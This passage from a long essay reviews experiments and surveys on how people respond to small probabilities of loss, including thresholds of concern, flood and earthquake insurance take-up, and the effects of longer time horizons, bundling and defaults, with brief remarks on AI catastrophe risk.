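People may not have had much experience to learn from in the 50 rounds, so the results don't establish that experience fails to correct either mistake. If each round is independent, there is about a 60% chance (0.99^50) that a 1% loss never occurs in 50 rounds. In that case, someone who bid nothing throughout would finish with no sign that she had made a mistake.

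The bimodal response may also help explain the results of Laury and colleagues. At high probabilities, most people value insurance at roughly the expected loss, so many will find a fair premium slightly too high. At 1%, everyone in the high-bidding group will accept a fair premium. If that group is large enough, more people will buy insurance at 1% than at a higher probability, even though some of those who refuse at 1% think it is worth nothing. Accept-or-refuse answers alone can't confirm this explanation, but it would make the two experiments consistent.

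### Choosing and pricing

*Black Swan Protection* (Ozdemir and Morone, 2012) compared the two ways of asking in an experiment with 96 people at the Max Planck Institute of Economics in Jena, Germany. Participants first earned between 200 and 500 units of experimental money by choosing among lotteries. They then faced a 1% or 0.5% chance of losing all or half of it. For each unit they had left, three randomly chosen participants would receive one euro and the others two cents.

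Half of the participants decided whether to buy insurance at the fair price. Their choices depended mostly on the probability:

| Chance of loss | Share buying, all at risk | Share buying, half at risk | Average offer, all at risk | Average offer, half at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.2% | 79.2% | 135.7 units | 106.1 units |
| 0.5% | 70.8% | 62.5% | 131.3 units | 102.7 units |

The other half of the participants named the most they would pay for insurance, and their offers depended mostly on the size of the loss. Halving the probability barely changed the average offer, while halving the loss cut it by more than a fifth. Someone who reasons by expected value would halve their offer in either case.

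Everyone who named a price offered more than the expected loss, so this experiment found no bimodal response. People with 500 units offered an average of 179 to avoid a 1% chance of losing everything, when the expected loss was five. The method may have encouraged such high offers. A computer drew the price of insurance at random from between zero and everything the participant had earned, and she bought at that price if she had offered at least as much. Someone who hears that insurance could cost up to 500 units may conclude that 179 is a moderate amount.

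Ozdemir and Morone also tried to measure p* directly by asking participants for the lowest probability at which they would buy insurance. The answers averaged 9%, 3.7%, 5.5% and 4.5% in the four situations. These averages seem inconsistent with participants' earlier choices, since most of those offered cover at the fair price had just bought it when the probability of loss was 1% or less, but a few large answers could explain them. If ten people out of 48 named 40% and the rest named 1%, the average would be about 9%. Ozdemir and Morone considered the answers too high to interpret. They also found that participants' stated thresholds didn't help predict what they did, and concluded that most participants had no specific threshold probability.

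This is only one sample of students, and a person could use a threshold without being able to name it. Even so, the result suggests that asking people for their threshold is a poor way to find out whether they have one.

### Worry and ambiguity

Most real disasters have no agreed probability, so the experiments with known odds leave out ambiguity. In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012) gave some participants the exact probability of a large, very unlikely loss and gave others ambiguous probabilities. In both conditions, many people offered nothing for insurance and many others offered surprisingly large amounts. The bimodal response therefore also occurs with losses larger than $4 or $40.

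Ambiguous probabilities made participants more willing to pay for insurance. Fewer people offered nothing than when the probabilities were exact, and the rest offered more. We would expect the opposite if people used uncertainty about the odds as an excuse to dismiss a risk.

Schade and colleagues then found that how worried people were predicted their offers under ambiguity much more strongly than how likely they thought the loss was. They compared the two using elasticities, which measure the percentage change in the offer that goes with a 1% change in worry or in perceived probability. When they increased the ambiguous probability of a loss a thousandfold, people's offers hardly changed.

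A threshold can explain some of this insensitivity, because a person who values protection at zero will keep doing so as long as the risk stays below her p*. But a thousandfold increase should push the risk above some people's thresholds and make those who already pay willing to pay far more, which didn't happen. Perhaps participants who received only vague information perceived much less than a thousandfold increase.

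A 2002 working paper by Schade and colleagues makes the threshold account harder to defend. It compared "threshold persons", who paid nothing for cover, with people who paid far too much. The two groups differed in how concerned they were, but not in how they judged probabilities. The account could still hold if the unconcerned people had a higher threshold, p*, but then p* would just be another name for lack of concern, and an insurer could predict very little about who will buy from perceived probability.

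Worry and perceived probability may be harder to separate outside the laboratory. Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther (2002), in *Determinants of priority for risk reduction*, asked experts and nonexperts about a range of risks. They found that worry largely explained why some people wanted more action than others, but that worry depended largely on how probable people thought the risks were. Experts gave lower probabilities than nonexperts. The main findings for nonexperts held up in a second study of 91 people. If a high perceived probability causes worry, and worry causes people to pay, then a researcher who compares the two will attribute some of probability's effect to worry.

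Baron and colleagues also found that people worried more about a risk, and gave it a higher priority, when they believed experts knew about it. A vague probability raised offers in the insurance experiment, but people might therefore give a danger lower priority if they think nobody understands it.

Another way to separate cause from effect is to measure how much people worry in general, before they think about any particular loss. *Worry and the illusion of safety* describes an experiment that did this with a questionnaire and put real objects at risk, with a known and fairly high probability of loss. Habitual worriers usually offered more for protection, but they offered significantly less when the experimenters had given them the objects at stake. Low worriers' offers didn't change.

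In *Determinants of Probability Neglect and Risk Attitudes for Disaster Risk* (2019), Robinson and Botzen studied homeowners instead of students. In an online experiment, they separated the question of why some people offer nothing for flood insurance from the question of how much people are willing to pay. This avoids averaging the zeros with the high offers. They considered several possible explanations, including a homeowner's worry while deciding, the regret she expects to feel if a flood comes and she is uninsured, and her threshold of concern. They also compared real with hypothetical payments, using large sums.

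A homeowner may offer nothing for flood insurance because she thinks a flood is too unlikely to matter, or because she accepts that it could happen but feels no dread about it. Including both a threshold and worry among the explanations is therefore useful. However, if she says that floods are too unlikely to worry about, she may only be justifying a decision she had already made.

### Electric shocks and arsenic

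The insurance experiments mostly involve losing money, which frightens people less than pain or cancer. In Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiment, probability affected participants' responses far more when they faced losing $20 than when they faced an electric shock.

The median cash payments were $1 at a 1% chance and $18 at 99%, close to the values of about $0.50 and $19 that prospect theory predicts with the 1992 weights and the 0.88 power. For the shock, the medians were $7 and $10. If payments are proportional to decision weights, people gave a 1% chance of a shock about 70% as much weight as a 99% chance, far more than the 1992 formula allows. A single weighting formula can't produce both sets of answers, so the weight people give to a probability seems to depend on what might happen.

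The difference might also arise because a shock is harder to price than cash, and not only from emotion. People can easily work out that 1% of $20 is 20 cents. An electric shock has no price, so they may have named any modest sum that seemed reasonable, whatever the probability. Sunstein's arsenic experiment is a partial check on this, because everyone in it considered the risk of cancer and only the description of cancer changed. The median payment was higher for the larger risk only when the description was plain.

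But the averages rose with the risk under both descriptions, so the result depends partly on which summary one uses. This small exercise lends tentative support to the shock experiment but isn't a close replication of it. The insurance experiment by Schade and colleagues, which varied the probability of loss a thousandfold, supports the broader idea that people can be insensitive to probability when real money is at stake. It doesn't test whether a frightening description causes the insensitivity.

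The payments at the lowest probabilities matter most for the threshold claim. The median payment of $1 against a 1% chance of losing $20 was five times the expected loss. To remove a 1 in 1,000,000 risk of cancer, the median student offered $25 when the description was plain and $100 when it was gruesome. At those rates, a million students would pay $25 million or $100 million to prevent one expected case. If students ignored all risks below 1%, or even below 1 in 100,000, they would have offered nothing to remove the cancer risk.

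The medians don't rule out thresholds for some participants. Just under half could have offered zero without changing the median, so these experiments could contain a split like the one that McClelland and colleagues found. People may also have lower thresholds for frightening outcomes than for dull ones. An owner might ignore a 1% chance of losing $40 but not a 1% chance of a shock. In that case, her p* varies with the outcome.

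Zeckhauser and Sunstein argue that people who neglect the probability of fearsome risks will give up too much to avoid them, which leads to damaging overreactions in both private life and politics. The laboratory evidence supports their claim about individual payments better than their claim about politics. Someone who says she would pay $100 to remove a risk from her water hasn't had to vote for a tax, compare that risk with other risks that need funding, or persuade anyone else to pay.

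### Beyond the laboratory

University ethics committees don't allow experiments that could bankrupt participants. Most participants risk no more than a day's spending money, and under expected utility theory they have almost no reason to insure against losses that small. For someone with $20,000 whose utility is the square root of her money, insurance against a 1% chance of losing $60 is worth less than a twentieth of a cent more than the fair premium of 60 cents. For the owner of the flood house, insurance is worth about $530 more than the fair premium. A preference for insuring small laboratory losses therefore has little to do with the fear of ruin that makes disaster insurance valuable. Schade and colleagues used much larger stakes, but even a painful loss in an experiment is very different from losing a home.

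Real money makes people's answers more believable but doesn't solve this problem. Ozdemir and Morone's participants could lose hundreds of euros only if they were among the three who received the full exchange rate. For everyone else, 500 units were worth €10. Experimenters can make imaginary losses as large as they like, but participants then have to guess how they would behave.

Experiments that state the probability of a loss could also find little neglect of risks that many people neglect at home. In Kunreuther's account, a resident first has to notice a risk and decide that it deserves her attention. An experimenter does this for her by describing the loss and asking for a decision. Outside the laboratory, a homeowner who would value flood insurance highly if she considered it may go for years without thinking about it.

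The word "insurance" may also make people more cautious. *Exaggerated Risk* cites several studies in which people avoided risk more when they saw a choice as insurance than when they faced a mathematically identical gamble. When most people in an experiment insure against a 1% chance of a loss, they may do so partly because they think sensible people buy insurance. The results might not carry over to warnings about a danger that nobody sells insurance against.

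These experiments also deal with private losses. Each participant pays for her own protection and receives all of its benefits, whatever the others decide. A town that needs a levee has to persuade many people to share the cost, and some may refuse because they expect their neighbours to refuse. Efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe face the same problem. Insurance can't compensate anyone for human extinction, so people would have to support prevention, and someone who turns down insurance because it feels like a poor investment might still vote for a safety law. To test that in a laboratory, an experimenter would have to put a whole group at risk of the same loss and let its members decide together whether to pay to make it less likely.

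## Experiments on presenting small probabilities differently

If people refuse insurance because a probability sounds too small to matter, describing the same risk differently might prompt more of them to act. Researchers have tried restating a yearly risk over a longer period, comparing it with familiar dangers, covering several hazards in one policy, and giving people insurance unless they decline it.

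### A flood risk over thirty years

An owner who ignores risks below 2% will ignore a 1% yearly flood risk, but she might take it seriously as a 26% risk over 30 years. Some older studies suggested that presenting a risk over a longer period does make people take it more seriously. *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2002) reports that managers are far more likely to take an earthquake risk seriously as a 1 in 5 chance over the 25-year life of a plant than as a 1 in 100 chance each year. It also cites a study in which people were more likely to wear seat belts when told they had a 1 in 3 chance of a serious accident over 50 years of driving, rather than a 1 in 100,000 chance on each trip. The two figures agree for someone who makes about 800 trips a year.

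A homeowner decides about insurance every year, usually after another year without a flood, and she may come to trust her own experience more than any number she has read. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore tested whether the effect of the longer period would last when people made repeated decisions and saw the results.

In the first experiment, participants had $95 and could pay 45 cents, the actuarially fair price, to avoid a 1% chance of losing $45. Half read that the chance of a loss was 1% per play, and half that it was 26% over 30 plays. Everyone made the choice 15 times, knowing only that there would be fewer than 25 rounds. After each round they learned whether the loss had occurred, even if they had paid to avoid it. The experimenters had fixed the outcomes in advance, so that some people saw a loss in round 4, some in round 11 and some never. About one participant in 100 played for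 real money.

Later experiments presented the gamble as flood insurance, let losses carry over from one round to the next, and recruited people from flood-prone American counties. In the first round of each, more people bought protection when they saw the 30-year figure:

| Version | Participants compared | Rise in share buying protection |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract gamble | 1,076 | 11.7 points |
| Flood insurance | 2,076 | 15.2 points |
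| Flood insurance, losses carried over | 1,051 | 12.5 points |
| Flood insurance, flood-prone counties | 1,019 | 5.7 points |

The effect was smallest in the flood-prone counties, perhaps because 72% of people there bought insurance even when they saw only the 1% figure, compared with about 62% in the two earlier experiments.

The effect mostly lasted. In the first experiment, people gradually stopped buying protection, by about one percentage point per round, but at the same rate under both wordings. The gap between the wordings also persisted in the next two experiments, whether or not people saw a flood. The exception was in the flood-prone counties, where a flood in round 4 eliminated the gap in round 5. Insured people there tended to drop their cover straight after the flood, perhaps because they thought another was unlikely so soon, and the 30-year wording had led more people to insure,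 so more could drop out. The gap reopened later in the game.

These results show that the effect can persist through repetition and feedback, but 15 rounds of an online game are too short to show whether it lasts for years. A homeowner who hears a 30-year probability when she buys her house may have forgotten it ten years later.

### How people use the larger number

The larger number influenced people even when it had little bearing on their pay. In three of the four experiments in the table, the $95 was restored after every round, and one randomly chosen round determined what a winning participant received. Someone who never insured therefore had a 1% chance of losing money in the round that counted, however many rounds she played. The 26% figure was more relevant when losses carried over, but its effect was about the same size.

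A fifth experiment, with 1,081 people, varied the length of the period. First-round purchases were 14.1 points higher when people read "5% over 5 years" than when they read the 1% yearly figure. The increase was 16 points for 10% over 10 years, 17.3 points for 26% over 30 years and 16.8 points for 87% over 200 years. The differences among the longer periods were not statistically significant. This is roughly what we would expect if about one person in seven had a threshold between 1% and 5%, because raising the number further would not change their decisions.

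But people may also have discounted the larger numbers because they covered longer periods. Chaudhry and colleagues varied probability and period separately in a sixth experiment. Each of 2,303 people read a probability of 1%, 10%, 26%, 63% or 87% over either 10 or 200 years, then decided once whether to buy insurance. Fewer than 40% bought insurance against a 1% chance over 10 years, and more than 55% did so against a 10% chance. Purchases kept rising at the higher probabilities rather than jumping once, but people with different thresholds could together produce a gradual rise.

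When the stated probability was below 50%, purchases differed little between a 10-year period and a 200-year one, even though a 10% chance is about 1% a year over 10 years and about 0.05% a year over 200. People paid more attention to the period when the stated probability was 63%. Raising the probability from 1% to 63% increased purchases by 21 points when the period was 200 years, and by about twice as much when it was 10 years.

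Some people also misunderstood what the period meant. In the fifth experiment, purchases dipped in round 6 among those who had read about a 5-year risk, and in round 11 among those who had read about a 10-year risk. They seem to have thought they were safe once the period had passed without a flood.

The longer period might therefore work by misleading people about the yearly risk. To check, the experimenters showed both figures to one group in the flood-prone counties. When they pooled all the rounds, this group's purchase rate for insurance was 3 percentage points higher than that of people who saw only the yearly figure and 2.2 points lower than that of people who saw only the 30-year figure. So a little over half of the 30-year figure's effect remained when people also saw the yearly figure. This estimate is tentative, because the researchers decided to pool the rounds after their planned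 analysis found no clear difference.

In *Comparing the Effects of Behaviorally-Informed Interventions on Flood Insurance Demand*, Bradt (2019) asked 320 people online to imagine owning a $300,000 house with a 1% yearly chance of $75,000 in flood damage, and to say how much they would pay each month for insurance. Telling some of them that this meant a 26% chance of a flood over 30 years didn't significantly raise their offers. A third group saw the same figure along with photographs of flooding and facts about recent hurricanes, and offered about $12.50 a month more than people who saw only the yearly risk. This difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when Bradt accounted for people's stated motives for insuring, which suggests that the photographs and facts worked partly by strengthening those motives.

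Bradt's study was small, and nobody in it could lose money. Around nine in ten people who saw only the yearly risk were already willing to pay something, so showing a larger number could not have raised that share much. Their average offer of $58.30 was also close to the expected loss of $62.50. The study could easily have missed a modest effect like the one Chaudhry and colleagues found in the flood-prone counties.

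Bradt also tried to teach people to interpret probabilities by explaining what 1 in 100 means across many homes. Their offers fell by about $11 a month, and he suggests the lesson may have drawn attention to how small the risk was. If so, helping people understand a probability can make them less willing to act on it.

### Comparisons with familiar risks

Stating a risk over a longer period makes the number bigger, but people may still not know whether it is big. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) tested whether people could tell which chemical plants were safer when given information about the chance of a serious accident and comparisons with other risks, such as dying in a car accident. They concluded that people need fairly rich information about context before they can use such small probabilities. A single figure, or even a single comparison,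 may therefore not be enough.

Sunstein's law students did somewhat better with bare numbers. When the cancer was described plainly, their median payment rose with the risk, but less than proportionally.

What a number means to people can depend heavily on what they compare it with. In an experiment on airport safety equipment described by Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, one group valued equipment that would save 150 lives, and other groups valued equipment that would save some percentage of the 150. People who saw only one version valued the equipment more when it was described as saving anything over 90% of the 150 lives than when it was described as saving 150 lives. Most people can tell that 98% is close to the maximum, but neither 150 lives nor a one-in-a-million risk gives them such a scale on its own.

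Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues propose explaining a small risk by comparing it to a familiar one, such as the chance of a car accident. This could help people tell a dangerous industrial plant from a safe one, but it wouldn't necessarily make them buy more protection. Someone who learns that a plant is much less dangerous than her drive to work might reasonably worry about it less.

### Covering several hazards in one policy

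Kunreuther and Pauly's case for bundling was that an insurer could combine several hazards until the chance of at least one exceeded the buyer's threshold. Robinson and Botzen (2023), in *Can we nudge insurance demand by bundling natural disaster risks*, tested this with 597 homeowners in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. They asked people to imagine moving into a new house and to say what they would pay to insure it against each of three hazards, and against all three together. These were the Dutch figures:

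| Hazard | Yearly chance | Damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 1 in 1,250 | €80,000 | €64 |
| Fire | 1 in 2,000 | €128,000 | €64 |
| Burglary | 1 in 100 | €6,400 | €64 |
| At least one of the three | about 1 in 90 | varies | €192 |

Suppose a homeowner ignores risks below a threshold of 0.5% and otherwise reasons by expected value. She would pay nothing to insure against flood or fire and €64 to insure against burglary. If she applied her threshold to the combined risk of about 1.1%, she would pay €192 for the bundle, three times what she would pay for the separate policies. Someone with a 2% threshold would pay nothing even for the bundle, unless the insurer added enough hazards to raise the combined risk above 2%.

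Robinson and Botzen found no such gain. British homeowners would pay significantly less for the bundle than for the three separate policies combined, and Dutch homeowners showed no significant difference. Of the people who offered less than the expected loss for flood insurance, only 18% in the Netherlands and 8% in the United Kingdom would have bought the bundle at a fair price.

Earlier experiments had mixed results. In the 1977 study by Slovic and colleagues, 151 people spent 30% more on a policy covering both a likely and an unlikely loss than on two separate policies. Schade and colleagues found something similar when they offered 254 students fire and theft insurance for an inherited artwork. But in a 1979 study of students and insurance clients by Schoemaker and Kunreuther, people who would pay less for a combined policy outnumbered those who would pay more.

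Robinson and Botzen studied homeowners, who are more relevant to disaster insurance than students playing for points, but their choices were also hypothetical. One explanation is that people think harder about each danger when it is listed separately. British homeowners who had been flooded offered more for flood insurance but not for the bundle, perhaps because the other hazards drew their attention away from floods. A bundle might therefore attract people who ignore floods but put off those who already fear them.

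About 95% of British homes have flood insurance, because it is a standard part of home insurance there and mortgage lenders require it. Since people can't easily leave flood cover out, the high figure isn't evidence that they find the combined probability of several hazards more alarming.

### Insurance unless people decline it

A default is the outcome people get if they do nothing. *Default Options and Insurance Demand*, by Robinson, Botzen and colleagues, compared homeowners who had to opt in to flood insurance with others who had it unless they opted out. The opt-out version raised the chance of insuring by 17 to 18 percentage points in the Netherlands. It had no overall effect in the United Kingdom, although it increased cover among risk-averse people and among those who had neither experienced a flood nor bought flood insurance.

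The default therefore worked best on people with little experience of floods, who are also the most likely to ignore the risk. It could work without changing their view of the probability. The researchers attribute about a third of the effect to the regret people expected to feel if they were flooded without insurance and to their perceptions of its cost.

Defaults have also increased purchases of a real insurance product. Conell-Price (2021), in *Encouraging Resiliency With Auto-Enrollment in Supplemental Flood Insurance Coverage*, describes a study with an American insurer that sold an optional addition to its flood policies. For $35 a year, customers could get up to $10,000 towards rebuilding with flood-resistant materials. When the insurer included the addition by default, the estimated share of customers who bought it rose from 12% to 35%.

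The insurer assigned customers by region and date instead of at random. The researchers tried to account for this by comparing the same regions in the preceding year, when everyone had to opt in and take-up was similar. A bigger limitation for the threshold question is that every customer was already applying for flood insurance, so the study provides little evidence about people who think a flood is too unlikely to matter. Even with the default, about two thirds of customers went without the addition.

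### Who a larger number can help

When Chaudhry and colleagues first presented their gamble as flood insurance, about 38% of people refused cover when told the risk was 1% a year. About 23% refused when told it was 26% over 30 years. The change in wording therefore changed the decision of roughly two in five of those who would have refused. The others turned down fairly priced insurance even at the higher stated risk, so they must have had some other reason, such as a willingness to gamble or a feeling that insurance is a waste of money.

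The researchers suggest that five or ten years is long enough for presenting risks of at least 1% a year, and most of the participants they asked preferred a period of ten years or less. For a 0.1% yearly risk, they recommend, based on their experiments, quoting an 18% chance over 200 years, because 1% over 10 years may still sound negligible. However, few homeowners would find a 200-year period relevant to their plans. The researchers also suggest giving the yearly figure alongside the longer-term one, which would make it harder to mistake a larger number for a larger risk.

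Presenting a risk over a longer period is less useful for AI catastrophe, because most estimates are already cumulative. A forecaster who gives a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2100 has added up the risk over several decades. Extending the period to 2200 would raise the figure only if she thought that much of the danger lay after 2100. Officials who ignore a risk to their grandchildren are also unlikely to be moved by a risk to later generations.

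Comparing AI risk with a familiar risk might have more effect. At the rate of 1 in 2,000 a year that Robinson and Botzen used for house fires, a home has about a 3.6% chance of at least one fire between now and 2100. Many people insure against fire without considering one far-fetched, so the comparison might lead them to take a 3% or 4% chance of an AI catastrophe more seriously. But insurers can count house fires, while an estimate of AI risk rests on judgement, and someone who doubts the estimate has little reason to accept the comparison.

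## Who buys flood and earthquake insurance, and why most do not

Few Americans buy flood or earthquake insurance, even where both are known dangers. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (August 2026) cites an estimate by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the program, that about 4% of homeowners have flood insurance. Many of the other 96% live on high ground and have good reason not to buy it, so this figure is weak evidence of whether people neglect the risk. Take-up, the share of people exposed to a hazard who are insured against it, is more informative in areas that flood.

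### Take-up inside and outside the flood zones

Ordinary American home insurance doesn't usually cover floods. Homeowners need a separate policy, and most who buy one get it from the federal National Flood Insurance Program. The program had more than 4.57 million policies at the end of 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mitigation and Multiple Loss Properties*. FEMA maps high-risk flood zones, where the chance of a flood is at least 1% a year. The flood house in the earlier examples would just meet that threshold.

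Take-up inside these zones averages around 30%, according to Wharton's *The 3 Maps That Explain Residential Flood Insurance Purchases*. It exceeds 80% in a handful of mostly coastal counties and 60% in a few risky inland areas, such as Sacramento County in California. The Congressional Research Service's *Closing the Flood Insurance Gap* (2024) gives average take-up for counties that flooded between 2015 and 2017, using data that FEMA supplied in 2017:

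| Flood | Whole county | Inside flood zones |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, 2015 | 5% | 30% |
| Louisiana, 2016 | 17% | 31% |
| Texas, Hurricane Harvey, 2017 | 10% | 21% |
| Florida, Hurricane Irma, 2017 | 12% | 31% |
| Puerto Rico, Hurricanes Irma and Maria, 2017 | 0.2% | 1.9% |

The county figures include homes inside the flood zones, so take-up outside the zones was even lower. FEMA estimated in 2017 that 17% of the residents most affected by Hurricane Harvey had flood insurance. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, early estimates of take-up were 21% in the affected coastal counties and perhaps 1% or 2% inland.

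Homes outside the zones account for about 40% of federal flood insurance claims. Neptune Flood's *Bridging the Flood Insurance Gap* (2025) estimates that 77% of at-risk single-family homes outside the zones have no flood insurance. Neptune sells flood insurance, so it has an interest in publicising the gap. The figure covers only homes that Neptune considers at risk, so it isn't directly comparable with the county averages.

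The California Department of Insurance's *Earthquake Premium and Policy Count Data Call* reports that 15.2% of homeowners' policies in the state, and 12.5% of all residential policies, came with earthquake cover in 2025.

| Type of policy | Share with earthquake cover | Average yearly premium for it | Average amount of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 15.2% | $1,440 | about $890,000 |
| Condominium | 14.1% | $538 | about $42,000 |
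| Renters | 13.3% | $87 | about $30,000 |
| Mobile home | 19.0% | $340 | about $171,000 |

The last column shows the total amount of earthquake cover divided by the number of policies. The shares cover only people who already insure their homes or belongings against other dangers, and would be lower if they included households with no insurance.

### Asking homeowners about their threshold

If most homeowners thought the risk was below their threshold of concern, p*, few would buy insurance. But low take-up could also have many other causes, so some researchers have asked homeowners how they think about the risk.

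In the 1970s, Kunreuther and colleagues interviewed 2,000 homeowners in flood-prone areas and 1,000 in earthquake-prone areas. According to Schwarcz's summary in *Regulating Consumer Demand in Insurance Markets* (2010), Californians in earthquake areas had made hardly any effort to learn what insurance they could buy, and this wasn't because they expected the government to rescue them. Many homeowners in flood-prone areas went without insurance even though the government heavily subsidised it.

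These interviews fit Kunreuther's view that people must notice a risk before they weigh the price of protection, but they don't show that people ignored the risk because its probability was low. A homeowner might never ask about insurance because she expects the process to be tedious, as in the search-cost model, or because she has never thought about earthquakes.

Botzen and colleagues asked about the threshold more directly. In March and April 2013, interviewers telephoned 1,035 homeowners in flood-prone parts of New York City. They explained that some people think the probability of a flood is below their "threshold level of concern", or "too low to be concerned about", and asked the homeowners whether this applied to them. Of the homeowners, 28% said yes, 68% said no and 4% said they didn't know.

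The survey took place about five months after Hurricane Sandy, which had damaged the homes of around 70% of respondents. Only 20% of households in the area Sandy flooded had flood insurance when it hit. The share who called the risk too low to worry about was probably larger before the storm, since 62% of homeowners said Sandy had made them think the risk was higher.

The people who said yes didn't have very different beliefs about the probability. After accounting for worry, income and other differences, Botzen and colleagues found that people above their threshold put the probability about 26% higher than people below it, for example at 1.26% a year rather than 1%. Those above it also expected about 16% more damage. Even with both differences combined, an unconcerned owner's expected loss would be more than two thirds of a concerned owner's.

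With a gap this small, it is hard to believe that everyone shares a threshold of, say, 1% or 2% and differs only in the probability they perceive. It seems more likely that thresholds vary a lot, or that people who aren't worried about floods say the probability is too low to worry about. But the comparison holds worry constant, which may hide some of the difference in perceived probability if people worry because they think a flood is likely. The answers also weren't significantly related to the flood risk that the researchers' model estimated for each home.

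Most New Yorkers in the survey did not think floods were extremely rare either. On average they expected one every 72 years, and their median estimate of the damage was $72,000. Someone who held both beliefs would expect to lose an average of $1,000 a year. About 17% thought floods would come less often than once in 100 years, and about a third of those expected one less often than once in 1,000 years. They might have given lower probabilities before Hurricane Sandy, but there was no earlier survey to compare with.

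### Measuring the threshold in the Netherlands

The New York survey recorded whether people were below their threshold, but not where the threshold was. Robinson and Botzen (2018), in *The impact of regret and worry on the threshold level of concern*, tried to locate it in an online experiment with 1,041 Dutch homeowners. Participants imagined owning a €240,000 house that could suffer €60,000 of flood damage, with €60,000 in the bank and no prospect of government compensation. They saw nine yearly flood probabilities, rising from 1 in 10,000 to 95%. For each, they could name the most they would pay for full insurance or choose to stay uninsured. The researchers used the first probability at which a person offered money as a measure of p*.

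| Lowest flood probability at which they would pay | Homeowners | Share of all participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 783 | 75% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 131 | 13% |
| 1 in 100 | 37 | 4% |
| 5% or higher | 31 | 3% |
| None of the nine | 59 | 6% |

Robinson and Botzen left the last group out of their analysis because people who refuse to insure even against a 95% chance of a flood can't be refusing because the chance is small. Of the remaining 982 people, 79.7% would pay something to insure against a 1 in 10,000 chance, so their thresholds must be lower than that.

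At a yearly risk of 1%, the level that defines an American flood zone, only about 9% of participants would pay nothing. Two thirds of them never paid at any risk level, so about 3% of participants would pay nothing to avoid a 1% risk but would pay to avoid a larger one. If American homeowners had similar thresholds, these could explain very little of the low take-up of insurance inside flood zones.

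But the experiment probably makes thresholds look lower than they are in everyday life. The smallest amount participants could offer was €1, so someone who would pay only €1 to insure against a 1% chance of losing €60,000 counts as having noticed the risk, even though she would never buy a policy at the fair price of €600. The experiment also drew participants' attention to the flood risk and asked them for a decision. Many answers were careless or confused. Of the 982 participants, 46% offered more at least once to insure against a less likely flood than against a more likely one.

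This difference in method may explain why 28% of New Yorkers said the risk was too low to worry about, while so few Dutch homeowners valued protection at zero. A person can be unconcerned about a flood and still name a few euros when asked what insurance is worth to her. Asking for that value comes closer to testing for a threshold heuristic in the strict sense than asking how she feels about the risk.

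Robinson and Botzen also asked how strongly people agreed that they would regret being uninsured if a flood came, and that they worried about flooding at their current home. People who expected more regret or worried more had lower thresholds, but regret and worry together explained only about 2% of the variation in thresholds, or about 4% after the researchers excluded everyone who had given inconsistent answers. People's worry about their actual home may be a poor guide to their choices about an imaginary one, especially in a country where most people trust the dikes.

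The chance to win real money made no difference to participants' thresholds. The real stakes were small, though, because the experimenters paid only one of the 624 eligible participants, for one decision and at 1% of the stated amounts.

### Price

Congress created the heavily subsidised federal flood insurance program in 1968. RAND's *Evaluating National Flood Insurance* reports that few property owners bought policies in the program's first years. This looks like strong evidence for the threshold heuristic, because a discount won't persuade someone who thinks a flood is too unlikely to consider.

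However, a subsidy to the program as a whole doesn't guarantee a good price for every homeowner. In *Risk Preferences in Small and Large Stakes*, Collier, Schwartz and colleagues (2017) estimated that 97% of the 103,080 households they studied, all of which held federal flood insurance between 2003 and 2008, paid more than the actuarially fair premium. The program could still have needed public money if it undercharged a minority of very risky homes or suffered a few catastrophic years. Someone who turned down a policy may therefore have been refusing to pay more than her expected loss.

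Prices also affect how many people buy. FEMA has been raising premiums towards the full cost of the risk, which the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, expects to take until 2037. A December 2025 study found that the increases had substantially reduced take-up, with steep declines in lower-income communities, according to Insurance Business' *Booming private flood insurance hasn't solved America's coverage crisis*. People who would have bought at the old price but not at the new one aren't treating the risk as zero, because they would still pay something for insurance. The study can't show whether people who had never bought insurance would buy it at a lower price.

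A high markup doesn't always put people off. Schwarcz describes a study in which households could insure against phone line repair costs. The insurance cost 45 cents a month and paid out 26 cents on average. Although the price was 73% above the expected loss, 57% of households bought it. People may accept such a poor deal because 45 cents is trivial, whereas the average earthquake policy for a Californian homeowner costs $1,440.

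At that price, a homeowner pays $1.62 a year for each $1,000 of earthquake cover. This would be fair if she expected to claim an average of 0.162% of the cover each year, equivalent to a total loss about once in 617 years. Someone who thinks an earthquake is less likely than that, or expects it to do only moderate damage, could turn down the insurance without using any threshold.

### Tight budgets

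Even fairly priced insurance can be more than a household can afford. In California, the average homeowner's policy costs $2,340, and the average earthquake policy adds 62% to that. Amy Bach of United Policyholders, a consumer group, thinks many people dropped their earthquake insurance because their homeowner's insurance had become so expensive.

Richer people seem to buy more disaster insurance. The Congressional Budget Office's *Flood Insurance in Communities at Risk of Flooding* (2024) found that properties at risk were more likely to have federal flood insurance in communities with higher median incomes, and in those where most homes were second homes. Californian figures also suggest that richer people buy more, since earthquake policies for homeowners there provide about $890,000 of cover on average, compared with about $690,000 for ordinary homeowners' policies. A threshold on probability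 alone doesn't predict either pattern, unless richer people have lower thresholds or think disasters are more likely.

In the Dutch experiment, participants with higher incomes tended to name a higher maximum price for flood insurance, but they were no more likely to start paying at a low probability of flooding. The same was true of participants with more education. Income therefore seems to affect how much people will pay for protection more than whether they will pay anything. However, participants were spending an imaginary bank balance, and people short of money might have answered differently if the money had been their own.

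Earthquake cover costs Californian renters only $87 a year on average, but they are slightly less likely than homeowners to buy it. If tight budgets were the main obstacle, we would expect renters to be much more likely to buy it. The comparison isn't decisive, because renters have less to insure, are often poorer and pay more per dollar of cover. Still, most renters who already pay for insurance could probably afford another $87 a year if they thought an earthquake was a serious threat.

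In Neptune's annual survey, nearly 70% of people without flood insurance gave a lack of perceived risk as their main reason, according to Claims Journal's *New Report Finds 77% of At-Risk Homes Outside FEMA Zones Have No Flood Insurance* (2025). This suggests cost was the main reason for fewer than a third. But many of the 70% may live where floods are unlikely, and others may find it easier to say they don't need insurance than to admit they can't afford it.

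### Expected government aid

A homeowner who expects the government to pay for repairs has less reason to insure. She may already accept that a flood is likely, in which case more convincing warnings won't persuade her to buy insurance, but a credible announcement that there will be no aid might.

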